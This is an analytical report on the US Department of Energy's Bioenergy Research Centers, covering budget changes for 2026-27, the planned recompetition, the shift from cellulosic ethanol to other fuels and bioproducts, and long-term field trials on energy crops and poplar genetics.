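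Congress instead gave BER $854 million, more than twice the request and only 2% below the previous year. But funding for Genomic Science fell 24%, from $340.9 million to $260.4 million, while BER's earth and environmental side gained 16%.

| Fiscal year | Stage | BER ($ million) | Genomic Science ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | 900.0 | 319.4 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 870.0 | 340.9 |
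| 2026 | Request | 394.9 | 166.5 |
| 2026 | Enacted | 854.0 | 260.4 |
| 2027 | Request | 396.0 | 136.1 |
| 2027 | House bill | 800 | Not known |

The administration then asked for nearly the same BER total again. The Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $396 million, a 54% cut. It requests $136.1 million for Genomic Science, even less than the year before. The stated reason was to reduce lower-priority work and focus on the administration's priorities, mainly artificial intelligence, biotechnology, critical minerals and quantum science.

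Officials gave no figure for the centres in that request. It commits DOE to supporting them but implies a large cut. If DOE paid the full $120 million it offered in 2023, the centres would take 88% of the Genomic Science budget, compared with 35% in 2025. The remaining $16 million could not cover the activity's other work, which includes research on microbes, plant genes and critical minerals, the computing platforms, and a new effort to build a synthetic plant chromosome.

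The House bill that the American Geophysical Union described in June 2026 would give BER $800 million, about 6% less than in 2026 and roughly twice the $396 million requested. Congress had rejected a very similar request the year before, so a budget closer to the House figure seemed more likely. The centres' share is still uncertain, since Genomic Science lost 24% in a year when BER as a whole lost 2%. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and it is unclear whether Congress has agreed on a final figure.

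The centres' funding has been stable only in a limited sense. Through three terms DOE paid them about what it had announced, and when the administration tried to halve BER's budget in 2026, Congress kept the total close to where it was. But directors have to make hiring decisions before Congress sets the budget. In the summer of 2025, a director hiring postdoctoral researchers had a five-year award from one administration and a plan from the next to shrink the teams. A careful director would have hired fewer people, and the money Congress later provided could not make up for the lost months. There is no public count of the posts the centres left empty.

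BER was also reorganising. In a briefing on 27 March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) presented a new structure, planned for June, that replaced BER's biological division and its earth and environmental division with one division for research and another for facilities and technology. The centres appeared by name beside Genomic Science on the old chart, but the new chart lists only two broad research groups, "Biodesign" and "Earth-Biology-Energy".

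### The next competition

DOE disclosed the recompetition in half a sentence of its fiscal 2027 request. The centres would continue basic research and bring more artificial intelligence into their plans "while the teams participate in a re-competition of the BRC program". The existing teams can therefore bid. DOE did not say who else could, what reviewers would judge, how many centres there would be or how much each would receive.

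A competition in 2027 fits the ten-year cycle, so it does not by itself suggest that DOE has lost confidence in the centres. The budget is different from 2016, when DOE expected to spend more than before, and all three incumbent institutions kept an award while a fourth joined. With a smaller budget, DOE would have to drop a centre or shrink all of them, and the request does not specify which.

It is also unclear when the competition will start. The centres are unlikely to be funded through the Office of Science's annual Open Call, which now takes most BER proposals. ExecutiveGov reports that the fiscal 2027 Open Call offers up to $400 million across seven programmes, and four centres at full size would use 30% of that every year. The office still plans separate calls for particular topics, and in March 2026 it opened one worth $352 million for its Energy Frontier Research Centers. The U.S.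 Department of Energy's page of BER opportunities listed no call for bioenergy centres in late November 2026, though one could exist elsewhere or be close to release.

The Center for Bioenergy Innovation reports in an undated notice, *Tuskan meets with leaders at the Office of Science*, that its chief executive, Jerry Tuskan, and leaders from the other centres met Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, to discuss the programme's future direction. The centre did not report any decision.

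The present awards end on 30 September 2027, which leaves little time for a new competition. In the last one, DOE took more than 15 months from issuing the call to naming the winners. At that pace, a call in late March 2026 would have produced winners in July 2027, in time for the new fiscal year. A call in December 2026 would produce them in about March 2028, more than five months after the awards end. DOE could shorten the review, since bidders in both earlier competitions had only six months to write their applications and judging and selection took the rest of the time. Alternatively, it could extend the present awards for a year, which would keep the teams together but would need money from the fiscal 2028 budget.

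## Moving the target from cellulosic ethanol to other fuels and chemicals

The centres that face another competition are no longer working towards the goal DOE announced in 2007. That June, the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, promised up to $375 million for three centres to speed up research on "cellulosic ethanol and other biofuels", according to DOE's *Energy Department Selects Three Centers for Advanced Bioenergy Research* (2007). The research was meant to help make cellulosic ethanol as cheap as gasoline by 2012 and cut gasoline use by 20% in ten years.

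The volume goal had already changed. In July 2006 it was 30% of the country's gasoline by 2030. In August Bodman spoke of 30% of all transportation fuels, as IndustryWeek's *U.S. Dept. Of Energy Invests In Bioenergy Centers* (2006) reported. The 20% goal set in 2007 had a much earlier deadline and counted savings from more efficient cars.

### How the wording changed

The Department of Energy always allowed the centers to work on fuels other than ethanol. Its 2006 call for proposals described ethanol as the "most plausible near-term candidate" but also mentioned aviation fuel among the alternatives. JBEI worked on other fuels from the start. Its chief science and technology officer, Blake Simmons, told Miller (2017), in *A Decade of Bioenergy Research*, that the institute was "first and foremost" seeking drop-in replacements for gasoline, diesel and aviation fuel.

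The phrase "advanced biofuels" changed meaning over time. In 2007 Senator Pete Domenici praised the new centres for work on "advanced biofuels like cellulosic ethanol", according to the Senate Energy Committee's *Domenici Praises New DOE Bioenergy Research Centers*. The energy law Congress passed that December also counted cellulosic ethanol as an advanced biofuel. By January 2018 the U.S. Department of Energy was using the term for "biofuels beyond ethanol". Because the term stayed the same, the change of fuel is easy to miss when comparing early and later documents.

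The U.S. Department of Energy formally moved away from ethanol in its 2016 call, which sought "specialty biofuels", defined as liquid fuels from non-food crops "other than ethanol". The department made bioproducts an equal aim, meaning chemicals that replace ones from petroleum or natural gas. In 2018 it widened the term to include new chemicals that nobody can make efficiently from petroleum.

With the 2023 renewal, one centre, the Center for Bioenergy Innovation, took on jet fuel as its target. It said it would develop crops and processes for sustainable jet fuel "to help decarbonize the aviation sector". In describing all four centres together, the Department of Energy mentioned only "bioproducts and bioenergy" and President Biden's goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

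In 2026 the emphasis moved from particular products to methods for engineering plants and microbes. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes the centres as working to "accelerate plant and microbial biotechnology innovation" and building artificial intelligence into their research plans. A slide headed "Biology on Demand" in a March 2026 briefing from the department's BER program shows a loop in which automated laboratories design, build and test organisms and learn from the results. The slide lists energy as one of six uses, along with chemicals, materials, processes, critical materials and national security.

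### What Congress scheduled and what companies made

Congress set a separate timetable for cellulosic fuel in the Energy Independence and Security Act of December 2007. The law required 36 billion gallons of biofuel a year by 2022, including 16 billion from cellulosic material, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. It required a billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2013, four times the amount in the earlier law.

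The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the standard, has to lower the cellulosic requirement when it expects companies to produce less than the schedule requires. It did so every year. The figures below are in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol, and those in the last column are approximate.

| Year | Congress's 2007 schedule | EPA's final requirement | Fuel that earned cellulosic credits |
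|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | under 1 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 250 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 410 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

Companies supplied about 4% of the cellulosic fuel scheduled for 2022, and hardly any of it was ethanol. In July 2014 the EPA began to count biogas as a cellulosic fuel. Buried paper, food and wood give off methane as they rot, and companies earn cellulosic credits by cleaning this gas and selling it as lorry fuel. Biogas has since made up well over 90% of the cellulosic fuel supplied. Cellulosic ethanol reached about 10 million gallons in 2017, probably the best year of the first plants, which was less than 0.2% of the amount scheduled for that year.

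The schedule ends in 2022, but the credits continue. In 2024 they totalled about a billion gallons, again nearly all from biogas. The EPA later cut that year's requirement because companies had fallen short of its forecast. Landfill gas requires no energy crops or engineered enzymes, so the growth since 2014 does not show that the centres' research has reached the market.

### The first plants

DOE tried to start the cellulosic ethanol industry and the research in the same year. In February 2007 it offered up to $385 million to six companies whose plants would together make more than 130 million gallons a year. By the end of 2019 none of the six was producing cellulosic ethanol commercially.

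Three of the six companies never finished a plant under the award. Iogen and Alico withdrew in 2008, and BlueFire moved its project from California to Mississippi, where it stalled. Range Fuels built a plant at Soperton, Georgia, to turn wood into gas and the gas into alcohol, but closed it in early 2011 after making little except methanol. The remaining two plants, designed to use maize stalks, opened in the autumn of 2014. Abengoa, a Spanish engineering group, shut its plant at Hugoton, Kansas, about a year later, when the parent company ran out of money. POET, a large American ethanol producer, and its Dutch partner DSM ran theirs at Emmetsburg, Iowa, until November 2019, when they ended commercial production and blamed the EPA's management of the fuel standard.

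DuPont, which was not among the six, opened the biggest plant of the period in Nevada, Iowa, in October 2015 and put it up for sale two years later. Verbio, a German company, bought it and converted it to make biogas from corn stalks. At full output the three Midwestern plants would have produced about 80 million gallons a year combined, while DOE's 2006 plan called for 600 refineries producing 100 million gallons each.

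Much of the trouble was mechanical. The bales of stalks contained soil and stones, and their moisture content varied. Grit wore out the machinery and wet fibre jammed it, so the plants ran well below capacity. POET and DSM did not announce until late 2017 that their pretreatment was running reliably.

Low output sharply raises the cost of each gallon when a plant is expensive to build. The Emmetsburg plant cost about $275 million, or $11 per gallon of yearly capacity if it could make 25 million gallons, while a plant using maize kernels cost around $2 per gallon of capacity. If the owners needed to recover a tenth of their investment each year, that would add $1.10 to the cost of every gallon at full output and $2.20 at half output. Bodman's target for 2012 was a total cost of $1.07 per gallon.

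The engineers who doubted in 2006 that biology was the main bottleneck were therefore at least half right. Genetically loosening cell walls would not have kept stones out of the bales. But the centres' work can make biorefineries cheaper to build, by developing crops that need milder pretreatment or microbes that do two jobs in one tank. Those results were not ready when companies designed these biorefineries, around 2010 to 2012, and the owners used maize stalks rather than the switchgrass or poplar that the centres were breeding.

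### Oil prices and the limit on blending

Cheap oil is the usual explanation for the failures, and the timing fits. From 2011 to mid-2014, when companies were building, crude mostly sold for around $100 a barrel. It fell below $50 by January 2015 and below $30 early in 2016.

Congress had partly protected producers against cheap oil. Whenever the EPA lowers the cellulosic requirement, it has to offer refiners a credit they can buy in place of the fuel. The credit costs $3.00 a gallon minus the wholesale price of gasoline, or $0.25 if that is more, with an adjustment for inflation. When gasoline gets cheaper, the credit gets more expensive, and refiners will pay more for cellulosic fuel to avoid buying it. The credit rose from $0.64 a gallon for 2015 to $2.00 for 2017. Producers could also claim a federal tax credit of $1.01 a gallon in the years when Congress had renewed it. DuPont gave up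 in 2017, the year the EPA's credit reached $2.00, which suggests that cheap oil was not enough to close a working plant. Cheap oil probably did more to prevent new plants from being built, because a bank lending for 15 or 20 years could not rely on a credit that the EPA reset annually or a tax break that Congress kept allowing to lapse.

The market for ethanol also had a limit that lower production costs could not remove. Most American cars of the time could use gasoline with up to 10% ethanol. Drivers used about 135 billion gallons of blended fuel in 2013, which left room for roughly 13.5 billion gallons of ethanol, and distillers were already making about that much from maize. The EPA had approved a 15% blend for cars built since 2001, but few filling stations sold it. A new gallon of cellulosic ethanol therefore mostly had to replace a gallon of maize ethanol, which was cheaper to make.

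The 2006 plan would have mixed 60 billion gallons of ethanol with the remaining 97 billion gallons of gasoline, so the average tank would have held 38% ethanol. The country would have needed different cars and new pumps as well as the 600 refineries.

Fuels that resemble gasoline avoid this problem. The Department of Energy's *Basic Research Opportunities in Genomic Science to Advance the Production of Biofuels* (2015), a white paper that laid the groundwork for the 2016 call, noted that many of the newer fuel molecules are closer to gasoline, diesel and jet fuel in energy density and handling.

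In principle the change costs nothing in energy. A microbe can turn one unit of glucose into two of ethanol and two of carbon dioxide, so 180 grams of sugar give at most 92 grams of fuel. The equivalent best case for a hydrocarbon, whose repeating unit is CH₂, is

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 4 CH₂ + 2 CO₂ + 2 H₂O

which gives only 56 grams. But a gram of hydrocarbon holds about 1.6 times the energy of a gram of ethanol, so the two come out nearly equal. The difficulty is in getting near the limit. Yeast has made ethanol at over 90% of the theoretical yield for a very long time, whereas a microbe needs a long chain of added enzymes to make a hydrocarbon, and loses sugar along the way. DOE moved from a fuel that was easy to ferment and hard to sell to fuels that are easier to sell and much harder to ferment.

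A fuel that fits existing engines does not guarantee a working business either. KiOR, a Texas company, used heat and a catalyst to make gasoline and diesel from wood at a plant in Columbus, Mississippi. Its fuels faced no blending limit, but the company went bankrupt in November 2014 after persistent trouble getting the plant to run at its designed output.

### Using chemicals to pay for fuel

Officials justified the other half of the 2016 target on economic grounds, writing in the white paper that a wider range of products could "increase overall cost efficiencies and provide market flexibility". The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers still argue in their May 2026 overview that bioproducts can help make advanced biofuels economically viable.

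A refinery can earn more from the same sugar by making some chemicals instead of ethanol. A gallon of ethanol weighs about three kilograms, so at $1.50 a gallon it sells for about 50 cents a kilogram. Each kilogram takes about two kilograms of sugar to make, so the refinery's revenue is about 25 cents per kilogram of sugar. A chemical that sells for $2 a kilogram, at the same yield, brings in four times as much.

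The argument weakens as the industry grows. If a refinery of the size DOE planned put a tenth of its sugar into such a chemical, it would make about 30,000 tonnes a year. Six hundred refineries would make 18 million tonnes. Only the largest bulk chemicals and plastics sell in such quantities, and they are among the cheapest. Valuable chemicals can support the first few refineries, but most have markets too small to support a fuel industry that replaces a large share of the country's gasoline. A company with a profitable chemical may also see no reason to make fuel.

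The case for lignin is stronger, because refineries get little from it now and using it takes no sugar away from fuel production. Tim Donohue, GLBRC's director, told Miller that his researchers had shown they could break lignin into ring-shaped compounds that the chemical industry needs. He described this as a potential gain for future refineries.

DOE's applied programmes have moved the same way. In October 2026 the department said its Alternative Fuels and Feedstocks Office would offer up to $60 million (National Law Review, 2026). Part of this would go to sites that turn biomass into sugars, bio-oils and other intermediates, and part to making chemicals and fuels in existing oil refineries. Both would spare companies some of the cost of building a complete new plant, a cost that badly hurt the owners in Kansas and Iowa.

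### A test for learning or drift

A programme that runs for twenty years ought to change its target at some point. The danger is that a funder who can always change the target can never be seen to miss it. Three questions help to tell the two cases apart:

- Did evidence force the change, or did a new administration or a fashion?
- Did the earlier results carry over to the new target?
- Did the funder openly close the old goal, with an account of how near it came and why it stopped?

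A change of target counts as learning if all three questions have good answers, and as drift if all three have bad ones. In other cases, the judgment depends on which answer is bad. Money is wasted when little of the earlier work carries over to the new target, but when nobody closes out the old goal, outsiders can't judge whether the money was well spent.

The gradual widening from ethanol to other fuels, up to about 2013, was well justified. The blending limit was strong evidence for it, the 2006 call had allowed for other fuels, and JBEI was already working on them. In 2012 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported pilot runs that implied a cost of about $2.15 a gallon in a mature commercial plant, and DOE's applied side treated this as meeting the ethanol goal. The figure was double Bodman's, partly because of inflation and higher equipment costs, and it came from a model of a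 plant that nobody had built. BER made no similar statement about the centres when it renewed them in spring 2013.

The 2016 change is harder to explain. DOE published its white paper in June 2015, when the plants in Kansas and Iowa had been open for less than a year and DuPont's had not opened, so the plants' failure cannot have driven the decision. The market had given DOE good reason to leave ethanol, but officials did not cite oil prices or the blending limit. They presented the change as an opportunity, writing that biologists could now make many more molecules and that methods for fuels also worked for chemicals. Both claims were true.

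In 2016, much of the centres' earlier work could carry over to other products. DOE listed six breakthroughs from their first decade, and five of them (on lignin, pretreatment, enzymes, plant genes and engineered microbes for advanced fuels) do not depend on ethanol as the product. The sixth, breaking down and fermenting biomass in one step, had mostly produced ethanol, and CBI had to adapt it. The centres had also gained a better basic understanding of cell walls, which is useful whatever the product. BESC's director, Paul Gilna, told Miller that at the start "we all thought it was simply about lignin", and that his researchers had since found that cellulose, pectin and xylan (a form of hemicellulose) also contribute to recalcitrance.

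DOE did not close the ethanol goal, however. In the 2016 call it wrote that progress on ethanol "can now be leveraged" for the new products, without giving a cost or a volume. In 2018 it described the programme as having "expanded" from ethanol and other biofuels to bioproducts, and the centres used the same verb in 2026, although the change began by ruling ethanol out.

CBI's choice of jet fuel is easier to defend. Batteries can power cars but are too heavy for long flights, so aviation will need liquid fuel for longer. Because jet fuel was a narrower aim within the 2016 target, CBI could build on its earlier work without closing anything. It also set a milestone that outsiders can check, Tier 1 validation, which is an aviation industry test of whether a fuel's properties suit existing and future aircraft. The weakness is that CBI's rationale relied on one administration's climate policy.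 CBI's entry in the May 2026 overview mentions fuels that blend with "existing transportation fuels" but does not mention jets.

Ethanol may even come back as a raw material for jet fuel, a use that avoids the limit on blending it with gasoline. In January 2024, the American company LanzaJet opened a plant to convert ethanol into jet fuel at the site in Soperton where Range Fuels failed.

Of the program's changes, the 2026 emphasis on artificial intelligence is the hardest to attribute to lessons from the research, at least as a change of target. DOE has evidence that the tools are useful, and cites CatPred, a CBI program that predicts how fast enzymes work from their sequences and three-dimensional structures. But the push came from the Genesis Mission, the department's plan to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and BER gives the same reason for changes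 to its weather models and its work on critical minerals. The centres' earlier work should remain useful, since such models need data like their two decades of measurements on plants and microbes for training. DOE still describes the centres' job as turning inedible plants into fuels and chemicals, so it may have changed the method and kept the 2016 target.

DOE has also changed its stated reasons for the work without comment. In 2018 it listed lower greenhouse gas emissions among the programme's benefits, along with rural jobs and fewer toxic by-products. It now lists energy security, a wider range of domestic products and better science for the bioeconomy. No finding about the climate value of these crops explains why DOE dropped emissions from the list. Some of the centres still give lower emissions as an aim, and JBEI describes its fuels as carbon-neutral.

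### Adapted, or missed and replaced

The mission arguably adapted, since ethanol was only a near-term candidate in the 2006 call. DOE paid for basic research, and the knowledge of cell walls, enzymes and microbes remained useful after the target changed. Holding the centres to ethanol would have been a mistake, because complete success in 2016 would have given the country more ethanol than its cars could use.

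The centres can also be judged by the 2007 announcement. Bodman said that they would provide the science "needed for bioenergy breakthroughs" to reach the 2012 goal, and the country missed that goal. It also missed the 2022 volumes by about 96%, even with landfill gas included. No later target for the programme as a whole has a price, a volume and a date. DOE wrote in 2016 of a "potential unbounded diversity of new molecules", and the definition of a bioproduct covers nearly any chemical except a drug, so a centre can hardly fail to make one.

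Which reading is fairer depends on whether the centres were responsible for the promise. In practice, they were not responsible for the 2012 part, because they opened too late to affect it and building refineries was never their job. The 2030 goal is different because it depended on the subjects the centres study. That deadline is now four years away.

The record supports the view that the change of products was an adaptation, but it also supports the critics on accountability. DOE could have met most of their complaint with a page in the 2016 call giving the cost that ethanol had reached, the volume that companies were selling, the blending limit, and how much the centres had contributed to lowering each barrier. Without that page, teams bidding in the next competition cannot easily tell which of the obstacles listed in 2006 the centres removed and which they stopped working on.

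## Field experiments and crops that need many seasons

DOE's 2006 plan depended on crops that yielded about twice as much as existing sources of biomass. To work on this problem, GLBRC compared ten cropping systems in the field, BESC (and later CBI) looked for useful genes in wild poplars, and CABBI engineered grasses to make oil. The plants' growth rate limited the speed of all this work.

### The cropping trial in Michigan and Wisconsin

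In spring 2008 GLBRC's agronomists planted the same experiment at the Kellogg Biological Station in south-west Michigan and at the Arlington research station in southern Wisconsin, which has more fertile soil. *GLBRC Biofuel Cropping System Experiment*, a methods page from the Michigan station's long-term ecology programme (KBS LTER), describes the design. Each site had five blocks, and each block held one plot of every cropping system in random order, so that a strip of good soil could not favour one crop. Each plot covered about 0.12 hectares, large enough for farm machinery.

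Four of the ten systems grew annual crops. One grew maize every year, and the other three grew the same rotation of maize, soybean and canola, each starting with a different crop. The other six were perennial systems, in which plants regrow from the same roots. They were switchgrass, miscanthus, poplar, a mix of native grasses, a restored prairie, and an abandoned field where the researchers harvested whatever grew.

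The team later changed most of the annual crops. It dropped canola in 2012 and added sorghum in 2018, the first season of GLBRC's third award. It left the continuous maize and the original perennials in place, and they were still growing in Michigan in 2022. It closed the Arlington trial after the 2017 season, when the second award was ending.

The researchers harvest the grasses every year and measure the gases leaving the soil throughout each growing season. They take metre-deep soil cores only about every five years, because soil carbon changes slowly relative to the large amount already there. They took the first cores in 2008 and the next in 2013, so the first award ended before they could measure any change in deep soil carbon.

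### What the early harvests missed

The first winter killed about 95% of the miscanthus at Arlington, Wisconsin, where the soil around the rhizomes (the underground stems that growers plant) cooled to below about −3.4°C, but almost none of it in the Michigan plots. A one-year trial would have ruled the crop out for Wisconsin. The team replanted, and from 2012 to 2014 miscanthus produced the most ethanol per hectare of the seven systems compared at both sites.

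That comparison comes from Sanford, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Biomass Production a Stronger Driver of Cellulosic Ethanol Yield than Biomass Quality*. They ground up samples of each crop, treated them with alkali and enzymes, and measured the glucose and xylose that came out. They then calculated the ethanol in a kilogram of biomass as

ethanol = (glucose + xylose) × 0.51 × metabolic yield

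where 0.51 is the theoretical limit in grams of ethanol per gram of sugar, and metabolic yield is the share of it that microbes reach, about 0.9 for these crops.

| Crop | Sugar released (g per kg) | Ethanol at Arlington (litres per hectare a year) | Ethanol in Michigan (litres per hectare a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize stalks and leaves | 328 | 1,121 | 878 |
| Switchgrass | 242 | 1,091 | 1,017 |
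| Miscanthus | 242 | 1,957 | 2,485 |

The sugar figure for the two grasses is their average. A kilogram of maize stalks gave about 40% more ethanol than a kilogram of grass, but miscanthus produced so much more biomass that it still gave far more ethanol overall. This is a reason for breeders with limited time to work on biomass yield before sugar content.

DOE's plan assumed yields that work out to 800 gallons an acre, while the best result in the table is about 266. The comparison is harsh, because the assay was a quick screen and a refinery should extract more sugar, and because the harvesters left about half of the standing miscanthus in the field. But the trial followed ordinary good farming practice, and switchgrass, the crop the plan relied on most, produced less than half as much as miscanthus.

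Losses at harvest were one of the main findings of the first six years. In *Comparative productivity of alternative cellulosic bioenergy cropping systems*, Sanford, Oates and colleagues (2016) reported that machines collected up to 60% less than the plants had grown, so researchers who clip small squares by hand would have overstated what a farmer could sell. Mixtures of many species did not produce the higher yields ecologists had hoped for. According to GLBRC, maize was the most productive crop at Arlington when its grain was included, followed closely by miscanthus, switchgrass, poplar and the native grasses. On the poorer Michigan soil, some perennials yielded as much as the whole maize plant or more.

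Poplar took the longest to reach a first harvest. The team cut the trees after six growing seasons, in December 2013 at Arlington and January 2014 in Michigan. DOE had renewed GLBRC for a second term in April 2013, so its reviewers had no poplar harvest from the trial to judge.

### Yields that rise and then fall

The most important result on yield came in the fourth award. Tejera-Nieves, Córdova and colleagues (2025), in *Switchgrass (Panicum Virgatum) and miscanthus (Miscanthus × Giganteus) long-term yield patterns*, combined records from more than 200 plantings across Michigan and Wisconsin, each followed for 5 to 15 years. The plantings were at 12 sites, according to GLBRC's *Switchgrass and miscanthus long-term yield patterns reveal productivity declines*. Yields rose for four or five years after planting and then fell. Switchgrass lost 30% to 47% of its peak yield and miscanthus 14%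 to 40%. Year-to-year differences in weather were too small to explain the pattern.

A three-year study would have recorded only the rise in yield, and a five-year study would have ended near the peak. If a stand loses 40% of its yield steadily over the next ten years, it averages 80% of the peak, so a forecast made at year five that projects the peak forward overstates the harvest by a quarter. Tejera-Nieves and colleagues warn that global models of bioenergy with carbon capture may contain this kind of error.

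The finding also affects costs, since each replanting adds expense and reduces harvests for several seasons. The team's economic analysis suggests replanting switchgrass five years after its peak, when the stand is about 10 years old, and miscanthus nine years after its peak, at about 14 years.

Nitrogen fertiliser raised peak yields by 10% to 20% and reduced the later decline by 20% to 50%, but the fertilised stands still declined. A shortage of other nutrients may be the cause. In the years that Sanford and colleagues studied, the perennials received no phosphorus or potassium, while each autumn's harvest removed both. In Illinois, a researcher who tested soil under old miscanthus found it short of both, according to AlphaGalileo's *Illinois research uncovers harvest and nutrient strategies to boost bioenergy profits*. If these shortages explain much of the decline, farmers could prevent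 part of it, and the 2025 figures would be too pessimistic for an adequately fertilised crop.

*Yields of Miscanthus × giganteus and Panicum virgatum decline with stand age* (2014) had already reported a decline, based on 8 to 10 years of trials at seven sites in Illinois. Earlier studies in north-west Europe had found little or no fall in miscanthus yields. The GLBRC work covers more plantings over longer periods, and it estimates how far yields drop and when to replant.

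The work also needed money from more than one award. The Department of Energy's research database lists the 2016 yield paper under GLBRC's 2007 award. It lists the data for the 2025 study, GLBRC's *Switchgrass and Miscanthus long-term yield across Michigan and Wisconsin*, under the award that followed the 2017 competition.

### Greenhouse gases and soil carbon

Soil microbes turn some nitrogen fertiliser into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 270 times as strong as carbon dioxide by weight. During the first three years of the trial, the annual crops emitted about 2.4 times as much nitrous oxide as the perennials. Fertilised perennials emitted nearly three times as much as unfertilised ones. These emissions offset some of the benefit of the higher yields that farmers get from nitrogen.

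In 2020 a GLBRC team led by Ilya Gelfand compared emissions from biofuel systems, from field to car. Ethanol from maize stalks cut emissions by about 80% compared with petrol, and ethanol from restored prairie by about 290%. A cut above 100% means that the system absorbs more than it emits, in this case mostly because the soil was gaining carbon. The prairie had the best climate result for each unit of fuel, but it was among the lowest-yielding systems, so a farmer paid by the tonne would not choose it.

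These climate estimates depend on how long the soil keeps gaining carbon. After 12 years of one GLBRC comparison, the top 25 centimetres of soil held 28.4 tonnes of carbon per hectare under maize, 30.8 under switchgrass and 34.8 under native grasses, each with a standard error of 1.4. Soil under native grasses clearly held more carbon than soil under maize, but the difference between switchgrass and maize could easily be chance. Other studies of switchgrass also disagree. *Agricultural management legacy effects on switchgrass growth and soil carbon gains* (Chakroborty, 2025) tests whether how farmers previously used the land explains the conflict.

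Soil carbon gains may also slow over time. GLBRC's *Long-term study quantifies management impacts on soil carbon stores* describes a separate Michigan experiment in which researchers took soil cores in 2001, 2013 and 2022. Carbon built up more slowly after the first 12 years, so extending the early rate over several decades would overestimate the gain.

### Trials on marginal land

Both main sites grew maize and alfalfa before 2008, so they were decent farmland. The case for energy crops is stronger on marginal land, which is too poor, steep, wet or dry to grow food profitably, because crops there do not displace food. In 2013 Gelfand's team published 20 years of measurements from another experiment at the Michigan station, one that predates GLBRC. They estimated that the wild plants on an abandoned field, with some fertiliser, could yield about 63 gigajoules of ethanol energy per hectare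 a year, compared with 41 from a no-till rotation of maize, soybean and wheat.

The team then estimated that about 11 million hectares of marginal land in ten Midwestern states could supply 21 billion litres of ethanol a year. That is a useful amount, but it comes to only about 200 gallons an acre, a quarter of the figure in DOE's 2006 plan.

GLBRC has since planted perennial crops directly on marginal land, starting in 2013 with six sites, three in each state. At some plots, researchers use shelters that block part of the rain to simulate drought. Since 2018, they have also used identical shelters over switchgrass in the main Michigan trial to compare the results on more fertile soil. In their 2025 analysis, Tejera-Nieves and colleagues also found the rise and fall in yield in the marginal-land trials.

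Planting on old grassland can release carbon. GLBRC researchers converted three former conservation grasslands to energy crops, with and without ploughing. Over two years, planting without ploughing cut nitrous oxide emissions by about half and carbon dioxide emissions by about a fifth. In the switchgrass and prairie fields, the difference disappeared after the first year, so two seasons were enough to measure the effect of ploughing.

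### Wild poplars in common gardens

BESC worked with black cottonwood, a poplar that grows along rivers from California to British Columbia. Jerry Tuskan, who now runs CBI, had led the team that published its genome in 2006, the first for any tree. Because crossing trees is slow, the centre first looked for useful genes in existing trees.

The first step could begin right away because the wild trees were already grown. Researchers collected wood samples representing about 1,100 of them and chose 47 with extreme amounts or types of lignin. In 2011 they reported that these samples released up to 92% of the sugar in their cell walls after a hot-water pretreatment and enzymes. Trees with little lignin often released a lot of sugar, but some with an average amount also released exceptional amounts, so lignin could not fully explain recalcitrance.

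These samples could not show which genes mattered, because every tree had grown in a different place. A tree's loose cell walls might come from its genes or from growing on a wet riverbank. BESC needed common gardens, which are plantations where trees from many places grow side by side. Poplar suits common gardens because its cuttings take root, so the team could plant copies of the same tree at several sites in Oregon, California and British Columbia. Differences between kinds of tree in the same garden are probably genetic, while differences between copies of one tree in separate gardens come from the site.

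The trees in the gardens had to grow for several seasons before researchers could measure their height, the timing of their leaf buds, and their wood. Meanwhile, the Joint Genome Institute sequenced the trees. In *Population genomics of Populus trichocarpa identifies signatures of selection and adaptive trait associations* (2014), Evans and colleagues compared the genomes of 544 trees. They found 397 regions that natural selection seemed to have shaped, and these regions had more links than expected to traits such as growth and bud timing. Slater and colleagues cite the paper in their account of the centres.

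The method, called genome-wide association, tests each point where the trees' DNA differs to see whether trees with one version differ in the trait from trees with the other. The main difficulty is the number of tests. With about 18 million variable points, a normal 5% threshold would produce about 900,000 false links. The simplest correction accepts only results that would arise by chance less than about three times in a billion. Small effects rarely pass that test with 544 trees, so the team needed more trees and more accurate measurements, which require more copies of each tree at more sites.

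Researchers can locate a gene more precisely with wild trees than with crosses, because the DNA of wild trees has been shuffled over so many generations that a marker stays linked only to genes very close to it. In *High-resolution genetic mapping of allelic variants associated with cell wall chemistry in Populus* (2015), Muchero and colleagues first used crosses to find a broad region on one chromosome that affected the cell wall, then used wild trees to narrow it down.

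CBI took over the poplar collection in 2017. Around that time Oak Ridge released a dataset of more than 28 million variable points from about 900 of the trees. In 2018 the researchers linked lignin to a gene whose enzyme normally helps make the building blocks of aromatic compounds. This version of the enzyme unexpectedly also switches off other genes, including some that control lignin. Another search of the collection found genes linked to resistance to a fungus that causes stem canker, a disease that can ruin a plantation.

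At the end of 2024, a joint team from CBI and CABBI reported a poplar gene called *BOOSTER*. They had measured how 743 kinds of wild poplar responded to changing light and traced some of the variation to this gene. In the field, trees in which it was more active were up to 35% taller and had up to 88% more biomass. When the team raised its activity in another poplar, the plants grew up to 200% taller than normal. Those engineered plants were young, and trees that grow quickly when small can still make a poor plantation. Showing that the gain lasts until harvest would take several more years in the field.

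*Economic and Sustainability Impacts of Yield and Composition Variation in Bioenergy Crops* uses the same design for switchgrass, comparing 331 kinds in gardens in Tennessee and Georgia. It uses third-year yields and assumes they stay constant until near the end of the stand's life. GLBRC's 2025 results suggest that this assumption is optimistic, and the kind that yields the most in year three may not do so in year ten.

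### Engineered grasses at CABBI

CABBI's researchers had to learn to insert genes into each grass, test the plants in a greenhouse, grow them outdoors, and multiply them until a processing laboratory had enough to work with. By 2022 the centre had engineered sorghum, miscanthus and cane, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

The work on cane had progressed furthest. Its stems normally store sugar, and the researchers wanted them to store oil, which holds more than twice as much energy by weight. They added three genes and at the same time suppressed one that breaks oil down. The first added gene increased the supply of fatty acids, the second joined them into oil, and the third made a protein that coats the oil droplets. In a 2020 paper they reported that oil made up about 8% of the dry weight of the leaves and 4.3% of the stems in greenhouse plants.

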